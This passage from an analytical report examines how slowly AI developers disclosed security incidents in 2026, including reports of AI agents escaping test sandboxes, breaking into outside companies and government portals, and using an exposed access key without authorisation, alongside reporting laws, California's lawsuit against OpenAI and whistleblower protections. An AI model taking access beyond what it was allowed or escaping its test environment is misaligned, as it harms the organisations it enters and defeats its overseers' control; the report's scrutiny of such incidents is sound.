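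Google said it hadn't considered an announcement necessary because the models had done no damage to the companies they had broken into, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, added that the model had stopped in all three cases. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure.

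The difference in timing seems to come mainly from the companies' decisions, because the facts of the cases overlap. Google's case may have been milder than Anthropic's worst one, in which the model carried on after recognising that its target was real. But another of Anthropic's models stopped by itself, as Google's did, and Anthropic published that incident along with the rest. OpenAI's single break-in doesn't sound obviously worse than Google's three.

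Google's silence did limited harm. The three victims knew, at least eventually, and so did some authorities. Once Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had described the fault, other developers didn't need a warning from Google. But the public got a misleading picture of the problem's extent and nature. As Constantin points out, four developers separately losing control of their models would be alarming news about what AI can do, while one badly configured test environment is mostly a problem with a supplier. A joint announcement in early August would have made clear that it was the latter.

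Irregular could also have cleared this up. In August it declined to tell The Record whether the fault had affected any other clients, saying its investigation was still going on. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reported that Irregular's website already listed Google as a customer. A testing firm depends on developers for business and probably has to keep their results confidential, so it is not surprising that Irregular left the announcement to Google.

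Google could also see what had happened to the companies that disclosed first. Their disclosures had prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that they suspend development, and OpenAI had paused part of its own training for two weeks. Whether any of this influenced Google is unknown, but it would have made an announcement look riskier in September than in July.

### OpenAI's older incidents

OpenAI later disclosed a series of incidents it had found by reviewing its own records. It released six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Most of these were misbehaviour inside OpenAI or careless file uploads, and wouldn't count as security breaches. In the incident closest to a break-in, a model looking up earnings figures found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation.

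Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered these incidents. The dates include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public learned of those incidents 114, 69 and 38 days after OpenAI did. OpenAI explained that it had planned to publish several incidents together. It has now dropped that plan and will publish an incident even before it has fully fixed the cause.

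The company also set itself deadlines. Any employee can flag an incident for review, and OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Twelve business days is about two and a half weeks, much less than 114 days. More complex cases have no fixed limit and can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. These include break-ins at other organisations, the cases in which outsiders most need prompt news.

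The new process is for cases where OpenAI's models misbehave. As described, it would not cover a person getting into OpenAI's systems, so neither the 2023 break-in nor Hacktron's entry would have triggered a deadline.

More cases followed within weeks. By 26 September, OpenAI had said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and that a wide review of their internet use was still under way (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). "Interacted with" may cover anything from odd requests to a break-in. On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

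The Medicare case would be the most troubling of these if the dates are right, but they are unconfirmed. OpenAI's agents reportedly got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI reportedly found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, which would be a delay of 10 to 40 days. By comparison, Anthropic contacted its victims within three days. OpenAI could easily have needed 10 days to confirm what had happened, but a 40-day delay would be hard to excuse if patients' records were at risk.

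### How much of the delay is innocent?

Most of the time between these break-ins and their public disclosure passed before the developers knew about them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company discovered it on 24 July, 85 to 114 days later. It published six days after that. In an article by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called the failure to notice "negligence", which is a serious criticism but a different one from concealment.

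Large logs are a plausible reason for missing a break-in. Suppose someone spent five minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. Reading them all would take about 11,750 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. But Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting to search. The size of the logs therefore explains little of the delay once a company has tools to search them and decides to do so. (The search was apparently not perfect, because Lemieux and Abouzeid count four such incidents that Anthropic has disclosed.)

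The longer delay occurred because Anthropic had not been looking closely for breaches. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and that tests run by outside firms were the biggest gap in its monitoring. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." A developer that never looks can honestly say it has nothing to disclose. Late detection is therefore a weaker excuse when a company could easily have searched but put it off.

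Telling victims first is a good reason to delay public disclosure briefly, because it gives them a chance to fix the vulnerability before the news attracts other attackers. Anthropic allowed three days for this, then went public without having reached one of the victims. Fireworks told the public a week after first notifying Notion.

A longer wait can be justified when other companies have to make repairs. OpenAI's own repair after Hacktron's report took less than a day, but one of the flaws was in forum software made by Discourse, which also had to fix it. The researchers say the full repair was complete 72 hours after their first finding. That would leave more than 50 of the 55 days unexplained. Hacktron might have asked for time to prepare its write-up, or OpenAI might have seen no reason to publish at all.

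None of these explanations applies to Google, which had learned of the break-ins by the end of July and decided the public didn't need to know.

### Does it matter whether an outsider already knows?

If fear of exposure drives disclosure, cases that outsiders already know about should become public faster. The Hugging Face case fits, since OpenAI admitted its role a day after working it out. The Google, Hacktron and Cathedral cases fit less well, because an outsider knew from the start in each one, yet the public didn't find out for three to eight weeks.

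The difference may be how free the outsider was to talk. Hugging Face was an angry victim that had already gone public. Irregular was a supplier with clients to keep, and Hacktron and Cathedral were working under bug bounty programmes, whose rules often restrict what researchers can publish and when. An outsider who knows about a breach but has reasons to keep quiet puts much less pressure on the developer to disclose it. This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a handful, and it was devised afterwards to fit them.

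There is even less evidence about breaches that only the developer knew about. Anthropic's is the only confirmed break-in of this kind with known dates for both discovery and publication, which were six days apart. OpenAI's delays of 38 to 114 days mostly concern misbehaviour that harmed nobody outside the company, so comparing them with the delay for a break-in would be unfair to OpenAI.

A bigger difficulty is that if only the developer knows about a breach, the table will omit it unless the developer discloses it or somebody leaks it. Anthropic's disclosure in July shows that developers sometimes disclose voluntarily, but not how often.

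The same problem makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose developers disclose half of all breaches after 30 days and the other half after 300, for an average delay of 165 days. A table compiled 100 days after a group of these breaches would include only the first half and show an average delay of 30 days. Almost all the entries in the tables above date from the second half of 2026, so any slow disclosures from that period are still to come.

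The most informative cases are therefore those that a developer decided not to publish but that came out anyway, such as the break-ins by Google's model and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. The two companies had similar reasons for staying silent. Google said that the companies its model entered had suffered no damage, and OpenAI's executives reportedly said that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. Google did at least tell the authorities, which OpenAI reportedly did not. In both cases, the developer judged for itself whether the breach was serious enough to announce, even though the news would have embarrassed it.

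## Would the law now punish silence about a breach like that of 2023?

The law would probably not punish a private company for keeping silent about such a breach. If someone copied research discussions from OpenAI's staff chat, but no model weights or customer data, no AI law in force in mid-November 2026 would clearly oblige the company to report it. A company with listed shares might have to tell investors. The law most likely to require a report from OpenAI is a European one on personal data, and it would apply only because staff chats contain information about staff.

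The test below applies the reported facts of the 2023 breach to OpenAI as of late 2026, because some of these laws would not have covered the company in 2023. California's SB 53, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are well below that.

| Law | Report due on the 2023 facts? | To whom | In force? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
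| California's SB 53 | No | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Doubtful | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
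| California's data breach law | No | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes | No single cap |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Possibly, for staff data | A national data protection authority | Yes | 2% of worldwide revenue or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC Form 8-K rule | Only if the company is listed and the breach matters to investors | The public | Since December 2023 | About $1.2 million per violation, or the company's gain if larger |

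### The American AI laws

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026).

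A hacker who copies research discussions triggers none of these. Under the same definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt as a result.

California found that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, even though OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against the company, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED also notes that reporting an incident to the state does not make it public, so even a developer that complied fully could keep the news from its customers.

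Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED after the attack that he still thought it was strong. By September, Pho was reporting that Wiener thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a theft of weights even if no one had been hurt, as long as the theft was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. But it wouldn't have covered the 2023 break-in either, because the only thefts it listed were thefts of weights.

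New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The version that legislators passed in 2025 treated stolen weights much as SB 1047 did, and amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to SB 53. Neither version lists the theft of research secrets as an incident. Under Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, the answer also depends on whether the definition of an incident covers research secrets.

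Legislators wrote these laws this way because they wanted to prevent deaths and disasters, and a stolen training method harms nobody directly. It may help a rival or a hostile state build a dangerous model years later, but by then any harm would be hard to trace to the theft.

### The European AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Copying research discussions does not fit that definition, unless "harm to property" is read broadly enough to include the loss of trade secrets.

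The code of practice that accompanies the act is more promising. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model, such as the removal of its weights. A regulator could argue that details of GPT-4's design are related to GPT-4. OpenAI could answer that its weights and systems were untouched, and that the code can't require companies to report something the act doesn't define as a serious incident. OpenAI's argument looks somewhat better, but no court or regulator seems to have settled the point.

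The EU could still learn of such a breach by asking. The Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. Once asked, a company that had lawfully kept quiet would have to disclose the breach or break the law.

### The data protection laws

For two decades, American states have required companies to report stolen personal data. California's law covers specific combinations, such as a name with a social security number, or an email address with its password. If the hacker really took no customer data, OpenAI would not have to notify its customers. The law also covers employees, but OpenAI would have to notify them only if someone had posted that kind of information about them in the chat.

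The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person. A message with an employee's name on it qualifies. OpenAI now has staff in Europe, and a hacker who copied its company-wide channels would almost certainly copy some of their messages. OpenAI would then have 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk. It might well conclude that discussion of training runs puts nobody at risk, but that would be harder to argue if the messages also mentioned sick leave or complaints about a manager.

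This would be an odd way for the authorities to learn that AI secrets had been stolen. The data protection authority would receive a description of the break-in, but its job is to protect the employees, so it would have no particular reason to ask whether a foreign state now knows how to train a better model.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares are now listed, so it is subject to a disclosure rule that doesn't yet apply to OpenAI. A listed company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident must announce it on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and can't unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers unauthorised access that endangers any information on the company's systems, including research secrets as well as customer records. The US attorney general can allow a delay if the announcement would endanger national security or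 public safety.

News is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. OpenAI's executives reportedly kept silent because no customer had lost anything and the thief was a private individual, but neither reason would settle whether the breach was material. Investors might still care a great deal about the loss of a technical lead.

But the company still decides first whether a breach is material, and it has decent arguments for deciding that it isn't. In the 2018 study by Amir and colleagues, share prices barely fell on average after companies announced an attack. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that a few copied chat channels matter even less at a company worth $1.5 trillion. The SEC could answer that the study mostly covered stolen customer data, and that Anthropic's value depends on knowing things its rivals don't.

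Listing therefore wouldn't guarantee disclosure of a breach like the one in 2023, but it would make the decision riskier, because executives would have to reach a conclusion promptly and investors could later sue if that conclusion looked dishonest.

### Silence is often legal, but misleading people is not

A private company that has no reporting duty and no contractual promise to keep can generally stay silent about a breach, but it can't lie about it. The difference is clearest in securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that is misleading because of what it leaves out.

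That rule applies to private share sales as well as public ones. If OpenAI were selling shares and a buyer asked whether anyone had stolen its research, a false "no" could be fraud. Yahoo gave Verizon a false assurance of this kind. A buyer who doesn't ask gets much less protection.

Customers have similar protection, because federal law and California's Unfair Competition Law both forbid deceptive business practices. A developer takes a legal risk if it advertises strict control over its research after learning that an outsider has been reading it. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows the safety framework it must publish.

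This part of SB 53 may matter more than the reporting duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune. OpenAI disputed the claim. The dispute did not involve a breach, but the same provisions could apply to a developer whose framework described protections the developer knew had failed. Frameworks have to cover how the company secures unreleased weights but don't have to cover research notes, so a promise about weights would be easier to enforce than one about notes.

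The rules are strictest when officials ask questions. Making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and Uber's security chief was convicted of obstructing an ongoing inquiry. In July 2023, a few months after the break-in, the FTC had an open inquiry into OpenAI and was asking, among other things, how the company protected personal data. OpenAI's answers are not public, and nothing suggests that they were false.

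Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI made a false statement to anyone about the 2023 break-in. On the known facts, its silence was probably legal then and would probably be legal now.

### How far the fines move the decision

In the earlier example, disclosing a breach costs a developer $100 million, and exposure after a period of silence costs it $150 million plus a penalty. With no penalty, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 100/150, or about 0.667. The table below adds the maximum fines for failing to report.

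| Fine for silence | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of exposure exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.667 |
| $1 million (SB 53) | 0.662 |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, repeat violation) | 0.654 |
| $1.2 billion (EU AI Act, at $40 billion of revenue) | 0.07 |

SB 53's penalty cap changes little. The $1 million limit applies per violation (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*), but one hidden breach might produce only one missing report, and so only one violation.

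The European figure looks decisive, but it depends on several generous assumptions:

- The law covers the breach. If no report was due, the fine for silence is zero and the threshold goes back to 0.667.
- Exposure always leads to a fine, and the fine is always the maximum.
- The company's revenue in the year before the fine was $40 billion. At $13 billion, the maximum would be $390 million and the threshold about 0.19.
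- The costs of disclosure and exposure really are about $100 million and $150 million.

Suppose the company expects to pay, on average, only 5% of the maximum fine if it is exposed, because regulators are slow and cautious and lawyers are good. The expected fine is then $60 million, and the threshold rises from 0.07 to about 0.48. That is still better than 0.667, but a company that expects a 30% chance of exposure would stay silent.

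The last assumption is the most likely to fail. In the earlier example of a theft that takes 1% off a $1.5 trillion valuation, disclosure costs $15 billion and exposure costs $22.5 billion. Adding the full $1.2 billion European fine lowers the threshold only from 0.667 to 0.633. AI developers are valued at so many times their annual revenue that even a fine based on revenue can be small compared with what they might lose by disclosing a breach.

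Real executives don't weigh these consequences so neatly, and many would obey a clear reporting law because it is the law. That may be the best argument for extending a reporting duty to research secrets, even with a modest fine. Executives would ask the company's lawyers whether they had to report a breach, instead of judging for themselves whether anyone deserved to know, and they would find silence much harder to defend to the board.

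### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by AI agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a large number of people. Neither is a claim that OpenAI filed a late report, or failed to file one, under SB 53. Such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with the state's earlier finding that the attack fell below the law's threshold.

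Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. He alleges that the company assured people its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it removed safeguards from its experimental models and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew something was wrong and carried on, but if it missed them, its monitoring was poor and it did not yet know of an escape to conceal.

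He also alleges that OpenAI withheld information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts are right and use the same definition, OpenAI kept at least 53 incidents from the public, about two thirds of the total.

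This is one of the few figures for how often a developer discloses the incidents it knows about. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial or may never have affected anyone outside the company, and OpenAI may still have been reviewing some of them. However, Reuters reports that OpenAI's policy since 16 September has been to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", and by that standard the company would need to explain why it did not publish 53 of the incidents.

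The dispute over the state's investigation is more relevant to silence than the dispute over the attack. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state says it received public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that it can't tell because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

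OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He also cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that when the subpoena arrived, he promised to provide information about the attack and said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

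Pusateri has a point about the other developers, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into other organisations. But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was much larger than the incidents they have described, and the complaint is also about what OpenAI told the public and the state. If OpenAI did answer the subpoena mostly with blog posts, similar incidents elsewhere don't excuse that.

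The penalties could be tiny or very large. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. At a 30% chance of exposure, penalties would have to reach $183 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice, which would take about 36,700 violations. A count that high is possible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of individual misleading communications. The state also wants OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations, which could exceed the penalties.

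A state would struggle to use the same approach against a company that kept quiet about a breach like the one in 2023 and had made no specific promises about its research security. Public nuisance would be a poor fit, because a theft of research notes doesn't interfere with the public's use of anything. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law would require a misleading statement or some other unlawful or unfair practice.

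### The federal inquiries

A group of state attorneys general has called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that the testing is safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The group also wants OpenAI to protect employees who report harmful conduct.

A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that month, Axios reported. Neither appears to have produced public findings by mid-November.

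The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order governing the company's conduct, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. An order that required a developer to report every theft of research secrets would impose a stricter reporting duty on that developer than any of the AI laws in the table above. A Senate inquiry can't fine anyone, but it can demand documents and publish them, which raises the chance that a hidden breach will become public.

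### Punish the breach or the silence?

Heavy fines can backfire. If a company must pay $1.2 billion whenever regulators learn that someone broke in, it has a new and powerful reason to make sure they don't learn. The decision rule shows how strong this effect is. Let *B* be a fine for the breach itself, which the company pays whether it confesses or gets caught, and let *F* again be the extra penalty for silence. *D* is the cost of disclosure, *L* the loss from later exposure, and *p* the chance of exposure. Disclosure is cheaper when

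*D* + *B* < *p*(*L* + *B* + *F*)

A company that discloses pays *B* for certain, while a company that hides the breach pays it only if it is exposed. The fine therefore adds (1 − *p*)*B* to the advantage of silence. With the same costs as before, the results are:

| Fine for the breach (*B*) | Fine for silence (*F*) | Disclosure is cheaper if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.67 |
| $1.2 billion | None | 0.96 |
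| None | $1.2 billion | 0.07 |
| $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.51 |

If the same $1.2 billion penalty is for silence rather than for the breach itself, it almost guarantees disclosure instead of concealment. This is the case for penalizing silence, as SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer that reports a reportable incident on time owes nothing for the incident itself, although it could still owe a penalty if it had broken its own safety framework.

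The European AI Act does both. It requires adequate cybersecurity as well as incident reports, and a provider that reports a theft may be handing over the evidence that its security was inadequate. Regulators can soften this by going easier on companies that come forward, and the GDPR explicitly tells authorities to consider whether a company reported the problem itself. (Rules that promise such leniency in advance are a separate subject.)

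California's lawsuit raises the same problem. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and Bonta put that number in the introduction to his complaint. Another developer's lawyers could easily conclude that it is safer to tell the state less. But Bonta is also suing because OpenAI allegedly told the state and the public too little, so a developer that said even less might give him a stronger case. If a court finds against OpenAI, other companies' incentive to report will depend on whether it penalises the escapes or the misleading statements about them.

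Fining only silence removes one reason to prevent breaches. A developer already loses money when it discloses a breach, which gives it some motive to invest in security, but that loss doesn't include the harm to other people if a hostile state uses the stolen research. A legislature may therefore want to fine negligent security too. It would then have to raise the penalty for silence by more than the fine for the breach to keep the incentive to disclose unchanged. Every extra dollar of *B* requires (1 − *p*)/*p* extra dollars of *F*, which is about $2.33 when the chance of exposure is 30% and $9 when it is 10%.

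A developer can also avoid any penalty for silence by not looking for breaches. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has broken into its research systems. If the developer searches and has to disclose any break-in it finds, at a cost of $100 million, the expected cost is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million. If it doesn't search, and outsiders have a 30% chance of exposing a break-in, at a cost of $150 million, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $150 million, or $9 million. (This ignores the benefit of stopping an intruder who is still inside, which is often the main reason to look.) A penalty for hiding known breaches makes searching even less attractive, because it raises the cost of staying silent about a breach the developer finds.

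The same penalty would have to apply to developers that fail to look for breaches. Here, that means adding at least $183 million to the cost of an exposed breach that the company could have found with reasonable monitoring. In his lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire. If a court agrees, it will be harder for developers to use ignorance as a defence.

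## Can employees bring a hidden breach to light?

Employees can expose a breach that their employer has hidden. They may well have done so at OpenAI, where two people familiar with the 2023 break-in told The New York Times about it. American law protects employees fairly well if they report a break-in to the FBI, but hardly at all if they tell a newspaper. The FBI rarely publishes what it learns from such reports, so the public depends on employees telling the press.

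Outsiders have to find traces of a breach, whereas an employee may only have to attend a meeting. Suppose *n* people know about a breach, and each has a chance *h* of telling an outsider within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

In the earlier example, 500 people, each with a one in a thousand chance of talking, produced a 39% chance of exposure. If better protection doubled each person's chance of talking, the chance of exposure would rise to 63%, and tripling it would give 78%. The developer in that example did better by disclosing the breach than by concealing it once the chance of exposure passed about 66%. A small change in each employee's willingness to talk could therefore change the company's decision. However, real employees don't decide independently, and one dismissal can frighten hundreds of colleagues.

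### What keeps employees quiet

Staff at AI developers normally sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover security breaches as well as training methods. Some also sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even when it reveals nothing secret. An employee who breaks either agreement risks being fired and possibly sued, and one on a work visa who is fired may also have to leave the country.

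Many employees also own shares in the company. If news of a breach took 1% off the company's value, someone with $2 million in shares would lose only $20,000, so the threat of losing the shares altogether is a much stronger deterrent than the fall in price. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblowers. This is only a correlation, but it may be relevant to AI developers, which pay their staff heavily in shares.

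Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, just as they can't in Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal. A colleague wondering whether to speak up can't tell either, and may decide not to risk it.

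Employees may also doubt that hiding a breach is illegal, often with good reason. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do little to help an employee who believes only that the public ought to know about a breach. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign departure papers with a non-disparagement clause. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Kokotajlo says it was clear that he would lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, if he did not sign within 60 days. The shares were worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He refused to sign.

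Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. They bound former employees for life and forbade them even to mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. thezvi objected that a promise not to enforce a contract is weaker than cancelling it.

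These agreements could have helped to keep the 2023 break-in quiet. A former employee who had signed one could not safely say that OpenAI's security was poor, let alone describe a theft. The Times published its article on 4 July 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI gave up the terms. That change may have freed the article's two sources to talk, but nobody outside the paper knows whether they had signed anything. Aschenbrenner's podcast interview in June explains the timing at least as well, because it gave reporters a reason to ask about a security incident.

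### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

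They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by withholding vested equity.
- Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

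The fourth request caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that confidential information from a leading developer could be "outright dangerous" in public, and that the letter would let safety staff release it on their own judgement. He thought a narrower right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough. thezvi also thought the request was "asking a lot". The signatories had partly conceded the point by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should try it before going public.

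Achiam's objection is weaker for a breach than for something like a dangerous capability, because an employee can reveal that a hacker read the staff forum without revealing what the forum contained. The news could still do harm if the company had not yet fixed the flaw, or if the police were watching the intruder. Both risks are usually temporary, and neither would have justified fifteen months of silence about a flaw that OpenAI says it had fixed.

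Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. In a letter obtained by The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

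SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower awards. If the allegations about OpenAI were accurate, its agreements had much the same defect. The SEC does not appear to have announced any result in OpenAI's case, and a fine of that size would be negligible for the company.

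Former employees can now criticise OpenAI without risking their shares, if the company keeps its word. But dropping non-disparagement terms does not end the duty of confidentiality, so an employee who tells a reporter about an undisclosed break-in may still be breaking a contract.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff complained about its security both before and after the 2023 break-in. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in the November 2026 article that NDTV carried, that employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees had taken their complaints to top executives and the board, arguing that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

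Some complaints concerned how many people could see the company's code and research notes. The size and complexity of the code may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes (sealed-off environments where researchers test new models). Employees often changed the tools to suit their work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created a vulnerability. The article suggests that people inside the company knew about weaknesses in the testing environment, though it does not establish that anyone predicted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

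OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann responded to the complaints by saying that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and pointed to Dane Stuckey, who became its head of information security in October 2024. After Reuters asked for comment, the company said in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

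The internal warnings may have led to some of these improvements, but so may the break-ins and the press coverage. OpenAI moved many engineers to security work a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face and years after the first complaints. The warnings alone evidently didn't produce an effort on that scale.

### Whom the law protects

| Law or programme | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Remedies or rewards |
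|---|---|---|---|---|
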